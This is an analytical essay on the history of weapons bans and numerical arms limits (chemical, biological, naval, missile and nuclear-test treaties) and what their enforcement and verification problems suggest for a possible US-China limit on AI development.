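Several states have used chemical weapons since 1945, so their history offers more evidence than that of nuclear weapons about when a bright line fails. The two world wars are useful to compare because many of the same powers fought in both. On April 22, 1915, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. An 1899 declaration signed at The Hague had banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread such gases, but Germany's defenders argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain replied with gas five months later, and by 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 people. In the Second World War, the same powers had deadlier gases and better aircraft to deliver them, but they used almost no gas on European battlefields.

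As in Myerson's stag hunt, the threat of retaliation in kind can sustain either restraint or the use of gas, depending on what each side expects of the other. Fear of retaliation therefore helps explain why restraint lasted after 1939, but not why the Second World War began with restraint when the First had ended with gas.

### Why did European armies leave gas in storage?

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to use them if an enemy did so first. Schelling doubted that the Protocol explained the restraint. He thought it "only provided an agreement that both sides could keep if they chose to".

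Both sides feared retaliation. Germany secretly made about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies could make nerve agents too. In July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas. He dismissed moral objections, comparing the change in attitudes since 1918 to a change in women's skirt lengths. His planners advised against it, partly because Germany could gas Britain in return.

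The political scientist Jeffrey Legro pointed out that both sides also feared the bombing of cities, yet restraint on bombing had collapsed by the autumn of 1940. He attributed the difference to the habits of military organizations. British air commanders had built their service around bombing, while most armies saw gas as a nuisance that slowed an advance and burdened their own troops. Those armies prepared poorly for gas warfare and seldom pressed their leaders to allow it. In 1940, for example, Britain planned to spray mustard gas on any German troops who landed on its beaches, but found it had only small stocks of the gas.

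Richard Price, another political scientist, asked why armies had neglected gas. He traced the stigma against it partly to the 1899 declaration, which treated gas as a separate kind of weapon before any army had used it on a large scale. Many new weapons cause outrage and then become ordinary, but governments still felt they had to justify using gas. If Price is right, the stigma was one reason armies were unready to use it. The stigma did not depend on every leader finding gas repugnant. Hitler's government kept gas off the battlefield even though it murdered Jews and other prisoners with it on an enormous scale.

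By the spring of 1945 the United States had much less reason to fear retaliation, because Germany had surrendered and Japan had little ability to gas American forces. On May 29, after heavy American losses on Iwo Jima and Okinawa, the army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, proposed using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance. He argued that gas was no less humane than flamethrowers. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) uses the proposal to show that a taboo can stop restraining people when it conflicts with another norm. A commander who feels bound to save his soldiers' lives may decide that this duty outweighs the ban. Dolan adds that the state's decision may then depend on whether other leaders and the wider society see the same conflict. President Truman had not approved the use of gas by the time Japan surrendered in August.

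### Victims who could not reply

The ban had already failed outside Europe. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol but sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937, but almost never against American or British forces, which could have retaliated with gas.

The largest breach since the First World War came in the Iran-Iraq War. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, lost ground and began using mustard gas in 1983. The next year it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle. UN investigators confirmed in March 1984 that Iranian soldiers had suffered chemical attacks, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as the culprit until March 1986. Estimates of the number of Iranians killed by these weapons range from several thousand to about 20,000, and tens of thousands more were injured. The United States feared an Iranian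 victory and kept giving Iraq intelligence about Iranian positions.

On March 16, 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops and their Kurdish allies had just captured. The attack killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people, most of them civilians. American officials suggested that Iran might share the blame. In May the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war without naming Iraq, and told both sides to refrain. When 149 states met in Paris in January 1989 to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol, their declaration did not mention Iraq either.

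The witnesses in Hoffman and colleagues' model fail to punish a breach because neither can be sure that the other will join in. In the Iran-Iraq war, the main problem was that many governments did not want to weaken Iraq, even though they had good evidence of its chemical attacks by 1984 and could discuss it openly. A clear line does little good when the states that could enforce it prefer that the violator win.

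Saddam Hussein was more cautious about using chemical weapons against an enemy that could retaliate. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned of terrible consequences for Iraq if it used chemical or biological weapons, and Iraq did not use them against the American-led coalition. In March, soon after the coalition stopped fighting, Iraqi helicopters dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on Shiite rebels in southern Iraq, according to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for such weapons after the 2003 invasion.

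### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans making and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. It created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention now has 193 members, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 metric tons.

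The convention defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds an amount that fits that use. The definition closes loopholes like the one Germany's defenders claimed in 1915, because it applies regardless of the container or the particular gas. But inspectors may have to judge what a government intends to do with an ordinary chemical.

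### Syria and the red line

Syria had not joined the convention when its civil war began. On August 20, 2012, President Obama said that he would see a red line if "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons started moving around or being used. The phrase "a whole bunch" made the limit sound like a question of how much, rather than whether any were used. President Bashar al-Assad's forces began with small chemical attacks, which American officials took months to confirm. In June 2013 the White House concluded that these attacks had killed 100 to 150 people and promised the rebels more support. On August 21 rockets filled with sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus and killed about 1,400 people. This escalation looks like salami tactics, though Assad may not have been deliberately testing the American threshold.

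Obama prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and he then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. The threat of force had helped to remove most of an arsenal that bombing could not have destroyed safely, though critics saw the lack of air strikes as proof that Obama would not enforce his red line.

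The agreement let Syria keep chlorine because the country needed it for ordinary purposes such as treating water. In April 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left the country, government helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine on areas held by rebels. Assad had also kept some nerve agent. On April 4, 2017, a sarin attack killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base used in the attack. A year later, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, and American, British and French forces struck three sites. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019 and blamed the government for about 98 percent of them.

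Chemical attacks continued after the 2017 missile strike. They became rare after the larger strikes of 2018, but by then Assad had recaptured much of the territory where he had been using gas, so he also had less need for it.

Governments also disagreed about who should assign blame. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW found Syrian forces responsible for several attacks, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify perpetrators itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria and Russia said the Douma attack was staged, but the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023, almost five years after the attack.

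Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the new government helped inspectors make 32 visits and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents. In June 2026 the UN's disarmament chief announced the discovery of undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. The discovery showed that the inspectors had been right to doubt Assad's declaration, which they had never been able to confirm. But they found this cache only once a government wanted them to. Even now, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW does not expect a completely accurate declaration.

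The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By September the new government had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs. *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026) describes this as the first such work since 2014. In November the government announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

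### Tear gas in the trenches

The convention allows police to use tear gas and other riot-control agents but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. Soldiers who see a cloud of gas may not know whether it is lethal, and may respond with something worse. French troops used tear gas in 1914, months before Ypres. Tear gas can also make other weapons deadlier. American forces in Vietnam used thousands of tons of CS tear gas, partly to drive enemy fighters out of tunnels and bunkers. The US government argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas, but in 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that it did.

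Western intelligence services have found that Russia is using riot-control agents in the same way in Ukraine, to force soldiers out of their trenches and then fire on them, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026). Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 chemical attacks since 2022. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) reports that troops needed medical attention in 3,000 cases. In 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them, but the Russian state news agency TASS reports that Russia has deliberately not asked the OPCW for technical help in confirming its accusations.

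Assigning blame can be slow, as one incident shows. On September 20, 2024, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone and then something hitting the ground in their trench. A soldier found a silver-colored grenade, smelled a pungent odor and had watering eyes for about five minutes. Investigators collected the grenade and soil from beside it. The OPCW (2024) checked how they had handled the samples, and two laboratories independently found CS in both.

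The OPCW did not say who had dropped the grenade. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reported that, after the organization found CS in samples from other incidents, its staff said their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". Ukraine then investigated the Illinka incident with the OPCW's help. In November 2026, more than two years after the attack, Ukraine's report blamed Russian troops, partly on the basis of a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). On November 25, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop.

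The stigma seems weaker for tear gas than for nerve agents. In 2023, Meduza reported that a Kremlin-backed news channel had described Russian troops using tear gas grenades. Yet neither army appears to have escalated to nerve agents in nearly five years of war. If the accusation about chloropicrin is correct, though, the gap between the weapons already used and the deadliest chemical weapons is narrower.

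### Chlorine in Sudan

The chemical weapons allegations against Sudan's army are hard to settle because a government can buy chlorine openly, and the gas disperses quickly and leaves few distinctive traces. In April 2025 the United States announced that the army had used chemical weapons the previous year in its war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, but it published little evidence. That October the broadcaster France 24 reported that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine on a military base and an oil refinery north of Khartoum in September 2024. Its investigators traced the chlorine to an Indian exporter, according to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called the apparent use of a common industrial chemical "a disturbing precedent".

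More evidence came out in September 2026. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) describes documents obtained by *The Washington Post* that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. The documents came from Middle Eastern security officials, whose country Semafor's *New dossier sheds light on Sudan chemical weapons allegations* (2026) does not name. Separately, former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi and found credible evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals, but they could not identify the substance or conclude that the cause was a chemical weapon.

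In Hoffman and colleagues' example, inspectors either find chemical residue or they do not. Chlorine weakens that part of the argument because evidence of its use as a weapon is much less clear than it is for sarin, even though the rules against both are equally clear.

The accused government also controls access to many of the sites. Flatoff (2026) reports in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* that a Sudanese committee found nothing to support the allegations. The United States replied that such a committee could not replace independent verification and imposed more sanctions in July. Sudan says it invited American experts to investigate on the ground and received no answer.

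A former official told The National that the OPCW cannot open an investigation without a mandate from its members (*Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry*, 2026). Any member can request a challenge inspection, which Sudan could not simply refuse, but several governments have started by asking Sudan for clarification. Sudan will lose its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in May 2027, though this may not be a punishment, since Rwanda is losing its seat too.

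Each of these obstacles lowers the risk to a violator, and together they can make an attack worthwhile. Suppose a government gains 10 from a gas attack and loses 40 if other states punish it. It will hold back if the chance of punishment is above 25 percent. Suppose inspectors confirm 80 percent of attacks and identify the attacker in half of the confirmed cases, and other states act on half of those findings. The chance of punishment is then 20 percent, and the government attacks. If inspectors identified the attacker in 70 percent of confirmed cases, the chance would rise to 28 percent and the government would hold back.

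### Has the taboo failed?

The table compares cases by whether the target could have replied with chemical weapons of its own.

| Conflict | Could the target reply in kind? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany against the Allies, 1915–1918 | Yes, within months | Both sides used lethal gas |
| Germany and the Allies in Europe, 1939–1945 | Yes | Almost no use in battle |
| Japan against China, 1937–1945 | No | Japan used lethal gas |
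| United States in Vietnam | No | The United States used tear gas |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–1988 | Hardly | Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents |
| Iraq against the coalition, 1991 | Yes | No use |
| Syrian government against rebel areas | No | The government used sarin and chlorine |
| Russia against Ukraine since 2022 | No known arsenal | Evidence of tear gas, and an accusation of chloropicrin |

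States are more likely to use lethal gas when the victim cannot retaliate, but something else usually stops them even then. Since 1918 no state has used it on a large scale against an enemy with a comparable chemical arsenal. In 1991 Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons against the coalition but used them against rebels within weeks, which is hard to explain except by the coalition's ability to retaliate. Yet most armies that fought enemies without chemical weapons did not use lethal gas either. The United States had large stocks during the wars in Korea and Vietnam and left them unused.

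Only a small minority of governments have been accused of breaking the ban, and their example has not led other members to rebuild the stockpiles they destroyed. Some analysts still think the ban is failing. Mohanasakthivel (2025) argues that states and armed groups are increasingly willing to test or evade enforcement, often without significant consequences. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed great concern about the growing number of allegations.

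A violator's denial shows only that it expects admitting a breach to have consequences, though others see such denials as evidence that the taboo survives. allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) reports that Sudan's delegation reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to the convention while answering the allegations. Denial does constrain a government somewhat. To keep its story plausible, it cannot use nerve agents openly and often, and it has reason to prefer chlorine or tear gas, which usually kill fewer people. But Assad's government denied using chemical weapons throughout the war and still carried out hundreds of attacks with them.

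The stigma and the fear of retaliation seem to work at different stages. The stigma keeps chemical weapons out of most armies' plans, so most governments at war never seriously consider them. When a desperate government does consider them, fear of retaliation by the victim or its allies is more likely to restrain it than the stigma is. Outsiders have seldom responded strongly when the victim could not.

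This is mildly encouraging for an AI limit between the United States and China, since each could respond to a breach by dropping its own restraint. Countries without comparable AI industries would have to rely on others to respond, as Iran did in the 1980s. Inspectors would also face the difficulty they have with chlorine, because a forbidden AI project could use the same chips and data centers as a commercial one.

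## What did the secret Soviet biological program show about unchecked bans?

The Biological Weapons Convention is two decades older than the Chemical Weapons Convention and has no inspectors. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, then secretly violated it until the Soviet state dissolved.

According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office, the Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The convention also forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire them, and requires them to destroy any they hold. It sets no permitted quantity, but members may keep germs and toxins that they can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", because vaccine makers and medical researchers need them. Whether a laboratory is legal can therefore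 depend on what its government intends to do with the work, and a visitor may not be able to tell.

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union then settled the final text, dropping the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Soviet governments had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. The United States had decided that biological weapons were of little military use, so it seemed to risk little by signing a treaty that others might break. The Carnegie Endowment describes the resulting convention as essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security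 Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there.

### Civilian laboratories under military orders

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of a program that dated from 1928. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the program as by far the largest that any nation has undertaken. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organization that looked civilian but answered to the military's General Staff. Its cover was believable because the Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements. Together with three ministries, Biopreparat ran 40 to 50 research and production sites. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start production if a major war with the United States approached.

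Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that the program was kept more secret than even nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Few people on the General Staff knew about it. In the early 1990s, researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners about Cold War strategy, and the two resulting volumes do not contain the word "biological".

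Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists who worked on the civilian side. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed many of them for their 2012 history of the program. The history also draws on Soviet Central Committee papers and declassified British and American documents, according to CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland. The Russian military's archives remain closed, so any account of why Soviet leaders broke the treaty is partly guesswork.

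### Did the Soviet Union think the Americans were cheating?

Soviet biologists had fallen far behind their Western colleagues and wanted money to catch up. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, probably warned that the United States would turn genetic engineering to military use. He supposedly said the leadership would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not certain that he did. Nearly all the scientists interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to persuade the leadership. The generals believed the United States was ahead in the arms race, were inclined to copy any Western technology with a military use, and feared a war with China.

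The interviewed scientists who had worked in secret laboratories had all attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. In fact, the United States had destroyed its stockpile in front of reporters and was converting its laboratories to cancer research. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured some of them in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Supporters of the Soviet program could say that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, and touring empty buildings could not disprove this.

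American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. The FBI and the US Army were feeding the Soviet Union false information about weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the American program continued in secret. They ended the deception in 1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought such stories might have led the Soviet Union to expand its work on anthrax. In 2014, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. There is no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers, but these date only from 1986 to 1992.

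Zilinskas thinks senior Soviet intelligence officials must have known the American program was over. The belief that the United States was cheating therefore probably did more to motivate scientists and persuade doubtful generals than to prompt the original decision. But it also exposed a second weakness of unchecked bans, since the United States was keeping its promise and had no convincing way to prove it.

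### Sixty-eight deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people living near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, in the Ural Mountains, began to die of anthrax. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts the death toll at 68 or more. Soviet officials blamed infected livestock. Time's *New report on germ research* noted that the symptoms looked more like those of pulmonary anthrax, which people catch by inhaling spores.

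The United States asked for an explanation in 1980, and the Soviet government repeated its story. Some respected Western scientists found the story plausible, and in 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present it. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian and American researchers spent two years interviewing survivors and studying public health records. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported their conclusion that the spores had escaped from the military site. Secret programs seldom give a clearer sign of their existence than this outbreak, yet the cover story lasted more than a decade because no outsider had the right to inspect the site.

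### Defectors, an admission and closed doors

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the program. In March 1990 the American and British governments asked the Soviet Union to end it. They raised the matter as many as fifteen more times by July 1991, without success. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, repeatedly denied that the program existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Internal papers that Hoffman (2010) published show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up.

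Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, had believed the KGB's claims about the Americans. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and, by his own account, realized that the program had ended. He moved to the United States the following year. What he saw was harder to dismiss than what Petrovsky had seen, because the sites had done no weapons work for two decades, while the laboratories Petrovsky saw had barely begun their conversion.

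In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the program had violated the treaty and promised to close it. That September Russia agreed in a joint statement with the United States and Britain to open its military biological sites. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks between 1993 and 1996, when they ended. American and European aid achieved more, because outsiders who paid to convert Biopreparat's laboratories to civilian work could go inside and see the work being done. But the three main military laboratories stayed closed, and after Vladimir Putin came to power Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and said that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

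### Visible and hidden breaches

In February 1938 the Soviet defense chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that his country would obey the ban on gas and germ warfare but was "fully prepared" to use both if its enemies did. A threat to retaliate suits a ban on use, because the victim of an attack will usually notice it and can respond. But the Kremlin's civilian leaders thought Voroshilov had been grossly indiscreet, because he had revealed that the Soviet Union possessed such weapons. After 1972 the Soviet Union had a much stronger reason to hide them, because developing them was itself a breach.

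The other side can't respond to a breach it hasn't detected, and a clearer rule would not help it detect the breach sooner. In Myerson's prisoners' dilemma, three rounds of retaliation make a single round of cheating a loss. Suppose each round is a year and the cheating stays hidden for 17 years, roughly the time from the signing of the convention to Pasechnik's defection. At 2 a year the cheater gains 34, so retaliation that lowers its payoff by 1 a year would have to last 35 years to make cheating a loss.

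Britain and the United States did not restart their own biological weapons programs even after they learned about the Soviet one. They had already decided they could do without such weapons, and they had other important business with Gorbachev, including arms control and the future of Germany. A state can enforce a ban by threatening to drop its own restraint only if it would gain from doing so, or if its rival thinks it would.

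Seismometers can detect weapons development when it involves an underground nuclear test, while the use of a germ weapon might pass for a natural epidemic. Reciprocity works best when rivals can see the forbidden act and trace it to a culprit.

### Did the ban achieve anything?

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. The convention also made the Soviet Union's biological weapons less useful. Soviet leaders had to keep the arsenal secret, so they could not openly threaten to use it, and it could not deter enemies who did not know about it. There is no good evidence that they used any of the program's weapons in war, though fear of nuclear retaliation could explain their restraint even without the treaty.

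It is hard to know how many states the ban restrained. Many may never have wanted these weapons, and the United States gave them up under Nixon before the treaty existed. South Africa joined the convention in 1975 and began a secret program in the 1980s. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, also had a secret program. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors with sweeping powers took four years to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons.

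Secrecy could also help a violator. Zilinskas argues that Soviet planners valued biological weapons partly because an enemy that did not know about them could not prepare a defense. An unchecked ban may therefore be enough to restrain governments that are only mildly tempted to break it, or that need to display a weapon to benefit from it. It offers little protection against a government that badly wants the weapon and can benefit from keeping it secret.

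Hidden AI development could be more tempting than hidden biological work, because a government could use a secret AI system every day to speed up research or find weaknesses in a rival's computers. It would therefore lose less by not being able to deploy the system openly. Ordinary AI companies could also provide cover, as the medical industry did for Biopreparat, although the largest training runs may be harder to hide than a laboratory because they need so many chips and so much electricity. A rival that discovered a breach would have more reason to respond in kind than the United States had in 1990, since it would probably want the same technology. But it might also respond to a breach that never happened, because a government that had kept the ban would struggle to prove that it had. *Trump-Xi Summit*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, raises the related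 concern that perceptions may drive the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons more than actual capability does.

### Attempts to add verification

In the 1990s, members of the convention began negotiating a protocol to add legally binding checks. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. But even weak inspections might have mattered. If they had only a 10 percent chance each year of exposing a program like the Soviet one, the chance of hiding it for 17 years would be about 17 percent. This assumes that each year's chance is independent of earlier years, but a government that has fooled inspectors once may know how to do it again.

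In *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*, Sullivan (2021) urged members to abandon "all-or-nothing mindsets" and look for practical ways to improve compliance. The following year, the members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda.

On September 23, 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) saw an unexpected political opening. Fluegel reported that Russia had called the idea "brilliant", but that experts doubted AI alone could verify compliance.

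Little came of it when the members met that December. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the United States held a lunchtime event instead of submitting a working paper. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations and flag worrying research, and could "possibly support eventual verification measures". He returned to verification at the end of his speech but did not connect it to AI. Software can help analysts sort through information, but the Soviet government would not have declared Biopreparat's real work, so someone would still have had to get inside the laboratories.

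A separate agreement against using AI to create biological weapons would face the same problem. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for one as "disconnected from reality".

CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) records that the working group also failed to complete its report that December. By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text. The United States had raised questions about the phrase "legally binding", and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology remained deeply contested. The final session is due to run December 7 to 11. Even if it succeeds, the convention will still have no inspectors, because the draft would only create another group to discuss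 what verification might involve.

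## Have bans outlasted numerical arms limits?

The chemical and biological conventions forbid whole kinds of weapon. Governments have been less willing to give up warships and long-range nuclear missiles, so they have usually limited these by number. To compare the two approaches, we need to know what each agreement limited, how the parties checked compliance, how they got around the limits and how the agreement ended.

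### Warships by the ton

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 3. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total but settled for 60 percent after American codebreakers read a telegram telling Japan's negotiators they could accept that figure.

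The treaty did not provide for verification. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of why arms limits succeed or fail, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) suggest that the parties may have expected to see each other's large ships under construction. Warships are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much they weigh. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to dock at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over the 10,000 tons allowed for a cruiser, but they let the matter drop.

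Navies treated the size limits as targets. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let each navy build as many cruisers as it liked, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches, and all five navies soon built cruisers close to that maximum. Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons did not count, so Japan designed one to weigh less than that. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 ended that exemption and capped total cruiser tonnage, with a separate allowance for cruisers whose guns were larger than 6.1 inches. Japan then built cruisers with 6.1-inch guns on mountings that could later take 8-inch ones, and swapped the guns after it left the treaties.

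For more than a decade the treaties still prevented an expensive battleship race, which was what their parties most wanted. They collapsed over the ratio. Japan, which had conquered Manchuria in the meantime, demanded a common ceiling for the leading navies. The United States and Britain refused, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, far above the old limit of 35,000. Unlike a ban, which applies the same rule to every party, a cap on unequal forces has to assign each party a share, and governments may stop accepting their shares as their power or ambitions grow.

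### Missiles by the launcher

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. It froze for five years the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. The two sides chose launchers largely because their satellites could count them but could not see how many warheads each missile carried.

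By then the United States had begun fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. When it replaced 550 single-warhead Minuteman missiles with a version that carried three, it gained 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union followed with larger missiles that could carry up to ten. Both sides largely kept to the launcher caps while the number of warheads rose steeply.

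SALT II, signed in 1979, was meant to close this gap. If a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted toward a separate cap. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never approved the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, and more or less did until President Ronald Reagan abandoned it in 1986, citing Soviet violations.

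### Two limits on nuclear tests

Nuclear testing offers an unusually direct comparison, because the same rivals tried both a numerical limit and a ban and monitored both mainly with seismometers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Even the testing country could not predict a test's yield exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

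Measuring the other side's tests was harder, because analysts had to infer the yield from the magnitude of the seismic shock. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test registered about 0.35 higher than an American test of the same size. Analysts who applied the Nevada scale would overestimate the Soviet yield by a factor of about 2.7 and mistake a legal 150-kiloton explosion for one of about 400 kilotons.

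The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 each side let the other bring instruments to its test site to measure an explosion. They agreed on new inspection rules and ratified the treaty in 1990. By then the cap hardly mattered, because the Soviet Union held its last test that year and the United States stopped in 1992.

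The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 replaced a limit on the yield of nuclear tests with a total ban. It forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small. The treaty is not in force because it still lacks ratification from nine of the required countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Yet only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since it opened for signature.

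The current dispute is about tests too small for outsiders to identify. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno of the State Department accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and muffling it in a large underground cavity. China called the accusation groundless. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, confirmed that its instruments had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. But the network can reliably identify nuclear tests only if their yield is about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller, so the organization could not establish their cause.

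Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 American scientific review, which estimated that muffling a test in a cavity might reduce its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at China's test site. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of between 7.5 and 15 tons. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment meant to improve detection of such tests.

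The permitted yield is zero, but outsiders can be confident of a breach only above some yield that depends on the site and the instruments. Below that yield, compliance is as hard to check as it is for the ban on biological weapons. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts, notes in *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) that the three main nuclear powers have long suspected one another of secret low-yield tests.

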